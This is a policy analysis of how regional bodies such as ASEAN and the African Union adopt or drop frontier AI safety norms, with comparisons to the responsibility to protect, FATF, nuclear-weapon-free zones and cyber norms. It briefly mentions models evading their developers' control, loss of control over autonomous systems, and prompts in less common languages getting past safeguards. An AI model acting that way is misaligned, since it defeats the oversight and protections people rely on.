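A region with several sponsors can accept help from all of them and refuse any that comes with demanding conditions. This could explain why ASEAN has training programmes and innovation centres but no duties for developers. The Lowy Institute warns that members could also diverge, with some following the EU and others the United States or China.

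The evidence supports a simpler version of the explanation, in which the elements that disappeared in both regions were missing from the texts that the regions' most active sponsors promoted. None of the 2026 offers to ASEAN appears to include risk thresholds or a stop condition, so ASEAN had no such terms to refuse. Japan promotes the Hiroshima code, which has neither thresholds nor a clear trigger for stopping. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul, but its entry in ASEAN's July statement does not mention AI. In Africa, UNESCO helped the African Union with its strategy, and UNESCO's recommendation is about ethics.

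Either organization might not have adopted thresholds even if a sponsor had offered them. ASEAN's drafters could have found the Seoul commitments on their own, as the African Union's drafters found a background paper from Bletchley. But officials with limited time tend to start from the texts they are given, and few people seem to have given them the Seoul text.

### What a handful of regions cannot show

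The EU differs from ASEAN and the African Union in nearly every relevant respect. It has an extensive body of product law, a frontier developer of its own and more specialists, and it does not need a sponsor. But companies put pressure on the EU too, so pressure alone cannot explain why its rules are stricter. Any one of the other four factors, or any combination of them, fits the contrast between the EU and ASEAN equally well.

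To isolate one factor, a researcher needs cases that are alike in the others. Comparing ASEAN with the African Union helps a little, since neither has a frontier developer or can regulate companies, but they differ in both their sponsors and their norms. The Arab League and the OAS would be more useful for judging how much developers matter, because some of their members have frontier companies but neither organization can regulate them.

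Countries within one region make better comparisons. Singapore, Vietnam and Malaysia all belong to ASEAN, deal with many of the same sponsors, and have no home-grown company that signed the Seoul commitments. ASEAN's norms and the lack of developers therefore cannot explain why Vietnam passed a law and Singapore did not. Differences in their political systems and their trade with the EU might, and a researcher could check both across all eleven members.

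ASEAN's norms hardly changed between its first guide and the expanded one, and it gained no frontier developer, so neither factor can explain why the second guide added third-party testing, incident reports and a passage on frontier risks. The most likely source of these additions is Singapore, whose 2024 framework for generative AI has nine headings that the expanded guide closely follows. Singapore published a draft of that framework in January 2024, four months before the Seoul commitments, which may be why neither the framework nor the expanded guide has a stop condition.

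Japan's mapping exercise could provide the next test of these explanations. The Hiroshima code calls for developers to keep model weights in a secure environment, while ASEAN's guide has only general advice on security. If ASEAN's next guide adds protection of weights while the region still has no frontier developer, that will support the sponsor explanation. If the mapping shows the gap and ASEAN doesn't address it, the lack of developers will look more important.

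## Which older international norms survived regional adoption, and why?

Japan's mapping exercise is one new test, but regional organizations have been dealing with some older norms for decades. Governments have agreed to protect people from mass atrocities, to fight money laundering, to keep nuclear weapons out of whole regions and to follow certain rules in cyberspace. Southeast Asian states have dealt with all four while holding to non-interference, with widely different results. The region's culture alone therefore cannot explain the differences, and the way each norm works probably matters too.

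### The responsibility to protect

Under the responsibility to protect, every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it do so. If it manifestly fails, they should act together through the UN Security Council, with force as a last resort. An international commission proposed the norm in 2001, and the UN General Assembly endorsed a narrower version in 2005.

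The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 already gave it the right to intervene in a member state over "war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity", so it did not have to adopt the responsibility to protect from outside. Freire, Lopes and Nascimento, in *'Responsibility to protect' and the African Union*, describe this as a change from non-intervention to "non-indifference". They add that no other international organization has put the principle in its founding document.

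The African text is stronger than the UN's in some ways. It is part of a binding treaty, and the African Union has since set up a Peace and Security Council, an early warning system and a standby force. But the clause, Article 4(h), creates a right to intervene, not a duty. The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state, decides whether to use it. Presidents may hesitate to approve an intervention when the Assembly could later order one against their own governments.

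Burundi was the clearest test of Article 4(h). In December 2015 the Peace and Security Council approved a force of up to 5,000 and threatened to invoke the article if Burundi's government refused the force. It refused, and in January 2016 the Assembly dropped the plan. Perez-Leon-Acevedo argues that the article should have applied in Darfur and Libya too. In 2003 African leaders agreed to extend the article to serious threats to "legitimate order". Freire and colleagues treat this amendment as part of the treaty, but Svicevic points out that it had not entered into force.

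The African Union has responded to Sudan's current war mostly with statements. Its Peace and Security Council asked in May 2024 for a plan to protect civilians, and Sudan Tribune's *African Union condemns Sudan's RSF for El Fasher 'atrocities'* (2025) reports its condemnation of the paramilitary force that captured the city. Human Rights Watch's *Lack of Principled African Leadership, Action in Sudan* (2026) calls the African response "largely rhetorical". A senior African Union official told ISS Today, for *After a decade of AU reform, collective African security remains elusive*, that the main problem was too little support from member states, rather than the design of the institutions. The African Union has sent peacekeepers where governments agreed, as in Somalia, so the norm is not completely decoupled from practice. But the part that allows intervention over a government's refusal has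 survived in the text and not in practice.

ASEAN's members joined the UN consensus in 2005. According to Caballero-Anthony, they were wary of military intervention, if not hostile to it, and unsure whether the norm was relevant to their region. Some researchers nevertheless thought that Southeast Asia was localizing it. The political scientist David Capie disagrees, because he finds few signs of the local initiative that Acharya's theory requires. Some governments spoke of "sovereignty as responsibility", but they had not built the norm into their institutions. Outsiders did most of the campaigning, and no well-connected insider championed the norm. Governments took an "à la carte" approach, accepting the parts that threatened them least and quietly resisting the others. It was the norm's foreign advocates who changed it, stressing consent and training in the hope of making it acceptable.

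Later events support Capie's argument. *Contesting the 'Responsibility to Protect' in Southeast Asia* (Maulana and Newman, 2022) examines how the region responded to the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar and to the killings in the Philippines' war on drugs. Officials and other elites argued that ASEAN already had its own principles for dealing with abuses, and used this to justify doing little. Maulana and Newman call this "normative resistance". It is harder to answer than a plain refusal, because the officials could say they agreed with the goal.

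By Capie's standard, a regional text can use the phrase "AI safety" without localizing the norm. ASEAN's AI Safety Network is closer to localization than the responsibility to protect ever was, because Malaysia proposed it and has offered to host it. But the network takes up the parts of AI safety that require the least from governments.

### How money-laundering rules travel

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets the world's standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The members write 40 recommendations, which require, for example, that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

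Most countries receive the FATF recommendations through one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering or GIABA in West Africa. According to FATF (2022), 206 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations. Jurisdictions may adapt their measures to local circumstances, but the regional bodies all promote the same text and use the same method to assess compliance.

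In a mutual evaluation, experts from several governments review another country. Officials from Tanzania might assess Kenya, for example, using the same scale that applies to France. Reviewers give 40 grades for technical compliance, which is whether the country has the required laws, powers and procedures. They give another 11 for effectiveness, including whether authorities understand the country's risks and act on them.

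A country can face further review if it falls short on 20 of the 40 recommendations or on three of the six that FATF considers vital, or if its effectiveness is low on six of the 11 outcomes. It can also face review if it stays out of its regional body or delays publication of its results. Governments therefore cannot avoid the test by ignoring the regional body, whereas they could ignore any of the regional AI texts outside the EU.

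If the weaknesses are serious, FATF names the country publicly. FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring. A shorter list, often called the blacklist, covers countries that FATF asks others to act against. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Burma, though for Burma FATF asks only for enhanced checks. FATF cannot fine anyone, but the US Treasury's financial crimes unit tells American banks to take the lists into account. When they do, payments to and from a listed country can become slower and more expensive.

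By 2022 FATF had named more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa came off the grey list in October 2025, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo followed a year later. Vietnam stayed on the list, and *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that FATF put it on notice for slow reform. African and Southeast Asian governments thus already live with outside inspection and public penalties in one field.

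The inspections have changed laws much more than practice. The table gives FATF's figures for the 120 jurisdictions that it and its partners had evaluated by December 2021.

| Group | Satisfactory on paper | Effective in practice |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

In 2012 only 36% were satisfactory on paper, so the share more than doubled in a decade. Part of the gap between the two columns exists because FATF updated the grades for laws when countries improved them after their evaluation, but took the effectiveness grades from the original reports. On the recommendation about assessing risks, for instance, compliance rose from about half of the countries to 75% during follow-up. Better enforcement over the same years would not appear in the table. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. About half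 of the countries had adequate rules on disclosing who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively.

FATF itself says that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results. The timing of national risk assessments also suggests this. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment within a year of the inspectors' visit, which left little time to act on the findings. However, many smaller countries might never have written an assessment without the visit.

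The system also has a legitimacy problem. FATF looks for members with large economies and important banking sectors, and these members write the rules for more than five times as many jurisdictions. Its first blacklist, in 2000, named fifteen jurisdictions, all non-members. FATF has since become more even-handed. It has grey-listed South Africa, which is a member, and the regional bodies are associate members. Still, a small state has much less influence over the recommendations than France or the United States.

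### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region in the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, a year before the global Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature. Treaties for the South Pacific (1985), Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006) followed. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) finds that under all five treaties, no member may develop, acquire, possess, test or use nuclear weapons, or let anyone place them on its territory. The NPT does not prohibit hosting another country's nuclear weapons, and several NATO countries host American bombs.

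A regional nuclear-weapon-free zone cannot drop international inspections either. According to Roscini (2014), the UN General Assembly's 1975 definition of such a zone requires an international system of verification and control. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zones*, all five zone treaties oblige members to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Under such an agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

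Regions have used their freedom to add to this minimum, usually for local reasons:

- **The South Pacific**, where outside powers tested nuclear weapons for decades, also set out to keep the region free of radioactive waste.
- **Africa** prohibited attacks on nuclear installations, which no other zone treaty does, and tied the ban to a right to peaceful nuclear technology.
- **Southeast Asia** extended its zone to members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, far beyond their territorial waters.
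- **Central Asia** made an IAEA Additional Protocol compulsory, which gives inspectors wider access. Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2015) gives the deadline as 18 months after the treaty took effect.

The Southeast Asian treaty is the most surprising of the five. It was the first binding treaty that all ten states of the region signed together, and it requires them to admit international inspectors, though their security forum has none. ASEAN's dislike of outside checks therefore has limits. The treaty served the older aim of keeping the great powers' rivalry out of the region, and its members had mostly accepted the same inspections already under the NPT. In Acharya's terms, the norm could be grafted onto something strong and needed little pruning.

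Governments can also renounce weapons more easily when they do not have them. South Africa had dismantled its arsenal before it signed the African treaty, and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet weapons it inherited. The zones may mainly have recorded governments' earlier decisions and made them harder to reverse. Samuel and colleagues argue that the treaties also keep nuclear weapons out of regional rivalries, although they concede that an effect "expressed through absence" is easy to understate. Such an effect is also easy to overstate, and their evidence comes largely from consultations with zone officials and other experts. Many of those officials have reason to think well of the treaties. Argentina and Brazil provide firmer support, because both had advanced nuclear programmes and now inspect each other through a joint agency, alongside the IAEA.

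When a region adds ambitious terms to a norm, outside powers may refuse to endorse the result. Each treaty creating a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone has a protocol in which the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. None of the five has signed the protocol to Southeast Asia's treaty, partly because the treaty covers waters that their submarines and warships use. ASEAN has rejected the reservations they wanted. The United States has ratified the Latin American protocols but not those for Africa, the South Pacific or Central Asia.

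The regional institutions are often weak. Africa's nuclear commission got a secretariat only in 2015, lacks staff, and receives reports of uneven quality from its members. The Central Asian zone has no secretariat, and officials there have had trouble finding documents that their governments signed. These weaknesses matter less than they would elsewhere because the IAEA checks compliance. The zones have also kept working while global diplomacy has stalled. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that in May the NPT's members failed to agree at a third consecutive review conference.

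### ASEAN's checklist for cyberspace

ASEAN's adoption of the UN's cyber norms is probably the nearest precedent for its work on AI. A UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them that year. One norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Stimson Center's *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* explains that the norms are part of a wider UN framework that also covers international law, confidence-building measures and training.

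In 2018 ASEAN's ministers subscribed "in-principle" to all 11 UN cyber norms, according to ASEAN (2023), making ASEAN the first regional organization to do so. A checklist for putting the norms into practice followed in October 2024. The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* names Malaysia and Singapore as the checklist's champions. These two governments have also done the most for AI safety in ASEAN.

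ASEAN (2025) prints the agreed UN wording of each norm in full, followed by suggested policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomatic steps and ideas for training. Under the norm on misuse of territory, for example, a state that suffers an attack can notify the state the attack came from. The second state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean that it accepts the accusation. This is useful advice for an official who has never handled such a case. The steps are all optional, and governments need only consider them "in line with their respective national priorities and capacities".

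ASEAN kept every word of the original norms and added instructions. Its version is voluntary, but so was the original, so adoption did not weaken the norms. It is unclear whether states behave differently as a result. In APLN's *After the Checklist*, the analyst Gatra Priyandita praises ASEAN's progress but points out that the region has no shared process for deciding when someone has broken a norm and no agreed response to violations. He fears that the checklist will become "an annual box-ticking ritual". Members also differ greatly in their ability to investigate an attack, and publicly blaming a state goes against ASEAN's habits. He suggests that members begin by pooling forensic expertise, and that willing members go first with cases involving criminals. RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) is more positive about the region's progress, but also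 lists further use of the checklist among the priorities.

ASEAN copied 11 cyber norms word for word, but its AI guides include neither the thresholds nor the stop condition in the Seoul commitments. The cyber norms apply to states, so ASEAN's members could adopt them without changing who has to act. The members had also endorsed the norms at the UN, where each has a vote. The Seoul commitments came from companies, none of which were Southeast Asian.

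### Why did two of the norms last?

The table compares the norms on three features that might explain the outcomes.

| Norm | Text | Who checks | Cost of failing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to protect, African Union | Fixed in the founding treaty | Member governments | None that follows automatically | Wording kept, force against an unwilling government unused |
| Responsibility to protect, Southeast Asia | Governments pick the parts they like | Nobody in the region | Criticism | A few parts accepted |
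| Money-laundering rules | One text for all regions | Experts from other governments | Public listing | Laws widely adopted, weaker practice |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | A common minimum, with regional additions | IAEA inspectors | Report to the Security Council | Ban kept and often extended |
| Cyber norms, ASEAN | UN wording in full | Nobody | None | Wording kept, effect on conduct unknown |

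A fixed text preserves a norm's wording but seems to do little else, judging by the African Union's intervention clause and the cyber norms. The money-laundering rules and the nuclear zones combine a fixed text with outside inspectors and penalties for failing to comply. Since both cases have both inspectors and penalties, comparing them cannot show which matters more. FATF's figures suggest that inspection with penalties works best on what inspectors can easily check, such as whether a law exists.

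A rival explanation is that norms survived because powerful states wanted them to. The United States and other large economies wanted money-laundering rules and nuclear non-proliferation badly enough to pay for inspectors and punish offenders. Few of them wanted African or Asian governments to have a duty to intervene in each other's wars. On this view, strong checks show that powerful states care about a norm, and the norm might have spread without them. The Southeast Asian nuclear treaty counts somewhat against this view, since ASEAN's members wrote it and kept its wide maritime scope over the nuclear powers' objections.

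Both durable norms also treat states unequally. A few large economies write the financial rules, and the NPT lets five countries keep the weapons it forbids to its other members. Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia have accepted these arrangements, often with resentment, and they could reasonably ask for more say in AI safety norms.

### Where AI is different

AI safety norms would probably meet less resistance than the responsibility to protect has. That norm threatens governments themselves, so a regime that fears foreign intervention has a strong reason to weaken it, whereas the Seoul promises concern companies. AI safety norms also differ from cyber norms, because cyber attackers hide, while an AI developer normally announces a new model. That makes it easy to find out who released the model, though not to trace a criminal who misuses a downloaded copy.

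Three of the four norms regulate what states do. Only the money-laundering rules regulate private companies in detail, which makes them the most attractive model for AI, but they depend on governments having power over those companies. Nigeria can make a bank in Lagos comply because the bank needs a Nigerian licence, and FATF can put pressure on Nigeria. Putting Nigeria on a grey list for AI would change nothing at a laboratory in California. The list would have to name the countries where frontier developers are based, chiefly the United States and China, and these are the countries best able to ignore it. FATF's own members account for about 85% of the world economy, which gives its lists economic force. An AI body without the United States and China would not have that backing.

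Inspectors also need something to measure. The IAEA can weigh uranium, and it assumes that about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb. FATF's effectiveness grades depend more on judgement, but every assessor follows the same published method. Governments have no agreed unit for a model's ability to help a terrorist or evade its developer's control. The EU's computing threshold identifies which models to examine but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Until a measure of danger exists, an AI inspectorate would find it easiest to check whether a company has published a safety framework, and relying on that evidence encourages box-ticking.

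The last difference is how quickly the regulated activity changes. Money laundering has changed since 1967, while the definition of a nuclear explosion has not, and FATF has struggled to keep up. It had extended its rules to cryptocurrencies and other virtual assets by 2019, but Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF's sixth report on jurisdictions' compliance with FATF Recommendation 15* (2025) describes it still tracking which countries had passed the necessary laws six years later. FATF's evaluations are also slow. The round that began in 2013 had covered 120 of 205 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. FATF has since decided to shorten the cycle, but a frontier AI model can be obsolete within a year.

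## What should a safety norm fix, and what should it leave to regions?

Frontier models change faster than diplomats can revise a treaty, so a norm that fixed every detail would soon be out of date. But if it fixed nothing, each region could drop the difficult parts, as ASEAN and the African Union dropped the risk thresholds. Drafters therefore have to work out where regional differences do little harm and where one region's choice can endanger all the others.

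### Weakest links, best efforts and sums

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which examines global public goods. These goods benefit everyone, whether or not they helped to pay. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, explains how the goods differ in the cooperation they require. Some need only a single best effort. If one country builds a missile system that can divert an asteroid, everyone is safe. Others depend on the weakest link, as polio eradication does, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to stop it. Still others, such as slowing climate change, depend on the sum of many efforts, so a small country like Monaco makes almost no difference through its own emissions.

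Extra participants can hurt when all of them must comply, and help when only one needs to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers have promised to stop if a model is too dangerous, and that each keeps the promise with probability 0.9. If they act independently, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. With ten developers it falls to 35%. These figures are probably too optimistic, since a developer that sees a rival carry on is more likely to carry on too. Now suppose that five institutes search a model for a hidden danger and each has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%, and with ten institutes it rises to 97%.

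The table applies Barrett's distinction to the six elements of the Seoul commitments.

| Element | Type of problem | Whose conduct matters most | What a common text should fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Best effort for inventing tests, sum for covering languages and uses | Testing institutes, then every region | Methods and a format for results |
| Risk thresholds | Weakest link among developers | The most lenient developer | The levels and how to measure them |
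| Mitigation | Weakest link for a model's safeguards, sum for society's defences | Developers, then every region | Minimum safeguards at each threshold |
| Stop condition | Weakest link among developers | The few places that train frontier models | The trigger and what follows from it |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link among holders of a copy | Developers and data centres | Minimum protection |
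| Disclosure with outside scrutiny | Sum for incident reports, best effort for evaluations | Every region for reports, a few evaluators for tests | Incident categories and deadlines |

A stop condition should apply wherever someone trains a model with a listed ability, not only in countries that lead the field today. A Kenyan promise not to train dangerous models would add little to the condition now, because nobody in Kenya trains frontier models. But the number of places that can train a model of a given ability keeps growing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later.

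Incident reporting concerns every region from the start. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, on 28 October. Wong pointed out that most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see failures and near misses. Aviation authorities study near misses even when nobody is hurt, and Wong wanted willing countries to try the same for AI. If one region stays out, the others go without its reports but can still learn from their own.

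The reports can be compared only if everyone sorts incidents the same way. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* treats coordination problems like this one separately from problems of restraint. A country that adopts the common categories gets comparable reports and has little reason to cheat, much as it gains nothing by keeping its own version of international time. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How also saw evaluation and incident reporting as possible common ground between countries that regulate AI differently.

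Anomaly criticizes Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on cloning, where people disagree about what counts as a benefit. People drafting AI safety norms could make the same mistake. Almost everyone would benefit from preventing an engineered pandemic, and no country can be sure of keeping one out. A biased lending program can also do serious harm, but mainly to people in the country that uses it, so regions can set different rules for lending without putting their neighbours at much risk.

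### The case against a uniform text

So far, a few rich states and their companies have written most of the common text on AI safety. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, object that "club-based processes" such as the summits make decisions that affect people worldwide. Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley, but Thailand and Vietnam were not there. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a club forum and one open to all UN members, which met within about six weeks of each other in 2026. Frontier AI executives joined the G7 leaders at Évian in France, while all 193 UN members could take part in the dialogue in Geneva.

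The objection is partly about consent. Setting a risk threshold means judging how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. People in Lagos or Hanoi would suffer from an engineered disease as much as people in San Francisco, and perhaps more if their hospitals are weaker, but they receive a smaller share of the profits. They might want a stricter threshold, or a looser one if cheap and capable models would do more for their schools and clinics than for those of rich countries. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can set the threshold without finding out which they prefer.

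Drafters who do not know a region can also misjudge the danger there. Ee and Kraprayoon's main example is the scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. A UN report estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in such operations, many of them trafficked. A test that measures how much a model helps a skilled hacker would miss most of what it does for a scam centre, which needs to impersonate people convincingly and hold many conversations at once. These networks also defraud people outside Southeast Asia, including Americans, who lost an estimated $3.5 billion to them in 2023.

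The original norm may also deserve to change. The African Union's proposed ethics board departs from the Seoul commitments, but it is arguably better than letting companies judge themselves. Anyone who measures only fidelity to the original would count this change as a loss. Some theorists of language go further and argue that people create a norm's meaning by using it, so it has no true core to which a region could be unfaithful.

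Regions can also improve safety practice. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that prompts in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards, which makes "a vulnerability in one language a vulnerability everywhere". Developers in the region have built Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for Thai text, and their work also protects people who don't speak Thai. Singapore has moved from using international standards to proposing them. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that in April Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard method for testing generative AI that builds on its domestic tools.

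These are good reasons to change who writes the core of the norm, but weaker reasons to let every region write its own. A region that deletes the stop condition from its guide gains no say over developers in California or Hangzhou, and loses an argument it could have used against them. The claim about language does not settle the matter either, because people who disagree about what "safe" means can still check whether a developer released a model that had failed a given test. ASEAN's adoption of the UN's cyber norms suggests that governments will accept a fixed text more readily if they had a vote on it.

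### Singapore's proposal for a UN convention

In September 2026 several governments tried to widen the group. Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share incident reports and make sure every region has access to "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

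A meeting is a mild consequence for crossing a threshold, and the Call does not require the developer to stop while governments talk. But the Call does give regional organizations a specific task, which the Seoul commitments did not.

At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged governments to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He suggested a new institution that would do for AI what the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields, including setting common technical standards. He named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of rogue actors, and broad political, social and economic disruption. He argued that a lasting arrangement must give every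 state a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money.

In a framework convention, states first agree on principles and institutions, then negotiate detailed protocols. Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan cited the climate convention and the law of the sea as examples. The form does not guarantee success, since it produced both the Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the much less successful Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Governments agreed on Montreal two years after the ozone convention, but on Kyoto five years after the climate convention, which is a very long time in frontier AI.

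Singapore's proposal is also ambiguous about the stop condition. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. But he also called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He compared AI to a fast car that needs good brakes. A promise to hold back one dangerous model fits that comparison well, since the rest of the industry could continue, but negotiators who disliked the promise could quote his remark about a halt against it.

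Singapore could nonetheless plausibly promote a norm from within ASEAN. In 2025 it told the UN Security Council that it valued regional initiatives for "context-specific discussions" and supported ASEAN's AI roadmap (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It will chair ASEAN in 2027, so it can take a UN draft to its neighbours and bring back their objections. Laos or Myanmar may be persuaded less by Singapore's testing experience than by a promise of shared staff.

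Three years earlier, Ho and colleagues had described an institution much like the one Balakrishnan wants. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They expected the main difficulties to be persuading states to take part and keeping the standards up to date as AI improves.

### Precision or more signatures?

Governments sign vague texts more readily than precise ones, and military AI offers a rough comparison. Around 60 countries endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles that covered chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Neither text was binding, so the extra detail may have put governments off. But international politics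 had also changed between the summits, and it's impossible to tell from the signatures alone how much each mattered.

The widest agreement of 2026, the statement from the New Delhi summit, contains no binding commitments. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that 86 countries signed it, including the United States and China.

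Widmaier and Glanville (2015) argue in *The benefits of norm ambiguity* that ambiguity helps governments reach consensus on a norm, adapt it gradually and comply with it. They trace the responsibility to protect from the debates over Rwanda, through the reaction against the Iraq war, to the intervention in Libya. Research on human rights treaties supports part of their argument. Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky found that governments are more likely to enter reservations against provisions that create precise obligations. Very detailed rules can also contain loopholes that only a few experts understand.

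Researchers who favour precision reply that a government is unlikely to risk its own interests for a rule if it cannot predict how others will act under it. Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove and therefore to punish, and high compliance with a vague norm may mean only that almost any conduct complies. The responsibility to protect also supports their case. Its ambiguity may have helped states agree on it in 2005, but the African Union has not used force against an unwilling government.

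Barrett's distinction suggests that drafters can decide how exact the wording should be for each provision separately. Incident reporting depends on the total that members contribute, so a loosely worded scheme with sixty members may be more useful at first than an exact one with ten, and the members can tighten the categories as they learn. The stop condition depends on the weakest link, the least careful developer. Vague wording lets that developer decide what the condition means, even if a hundred governments without developers sign.

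The number of signatures is also a poor guide to whether the right actors have signed. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration for governments and companies (full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had taken part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

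### What each design choice costs

A safety norm with a short fixed core and an adaptable remainder would follow the example of the nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose treaties share a ban but differ in what they add. Drafters would have to agree on what belongs in the core, and every government would try to keep out the duty it likes least. Regions may also treat everything outside the core as optional. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a UN roadmap with separate annexes, including one on evaluating frontier models and another on the integrity of information. Separate annexes would help experts work in parallel. But if governments can accept them separately, a region could adopt the annex on information integrity and not the one on frontier models, much as Southeast Asian governments picked the easy parts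 of the responsibility to protect.

**Defined terms and thresholds** give evaluators something to check. Ministers promised shared ones in Seoul, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) covers a petition by more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and experts for "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The Paris Declaration, signed about seven weeks before that date, has none. Precise thresholds would deter some signatories and go out of date. A developer might also tune a model to score just below a threshold.

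**Separate duties for different kinds of state** would make the norm relevant to countries without developers:

- A state where companies develop frontier models would license or supervise their training, and enforce the stop condition.
- A state that hosts data centres would inspect how operators protect model weights, and require them to report intrusions.
- A state that mainly buys AI would ask suppliers for test results, report incidents and refuse models that break the core rules.

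Many states would have two or three of these roles. The Paris Declaration divides responsibilities between policymakers and developers, but it treats all governments alike. Its signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so there is very little to comply with in a country that has no such standards.

Hosting duties would have to be nearly uniform. If Malaysia inspected its data centres and a neighbour did not, a company could put its servers across the border, and a thief would look for the weights there. Inspections also cost money, and a government that wants investment may fear that they would drive it away.

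Dividing duties among states also risks leaving some with none. According to Anomaly, Barrett blames the Kyoto Protocol's failure partly on its design, since it applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others benefit without contributing. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that refused to comply faced trade sanctions once enough others had joined. AI duties that differed by role would avoid Kyoto's mistake if every state had at least one. But Anomaly doubts that design fully explains the protocols' different outcomes, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that Montreal restricted, while cleaner energy was expensive and energy companies lobbied hard against Kyoto.

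**Shared evaluators** would spare small countries from each building a testing institute. The signatories in Paris agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of tests. Ministries anywhere could then use the same thorough evaluation, but they could also all repeat the same mistake. In the earlier example, five institutes working independently had an 83% chance of finding a danger. If all five ran the same flawed test, the chance could fall back to 30%. A shared service should therefore pay for some tests that depart from its usual methods, including tests designed in other languages. Developers would also have to trust the service with access to their models, which Ho and colleagues expected to be difficult even for a joint research project.

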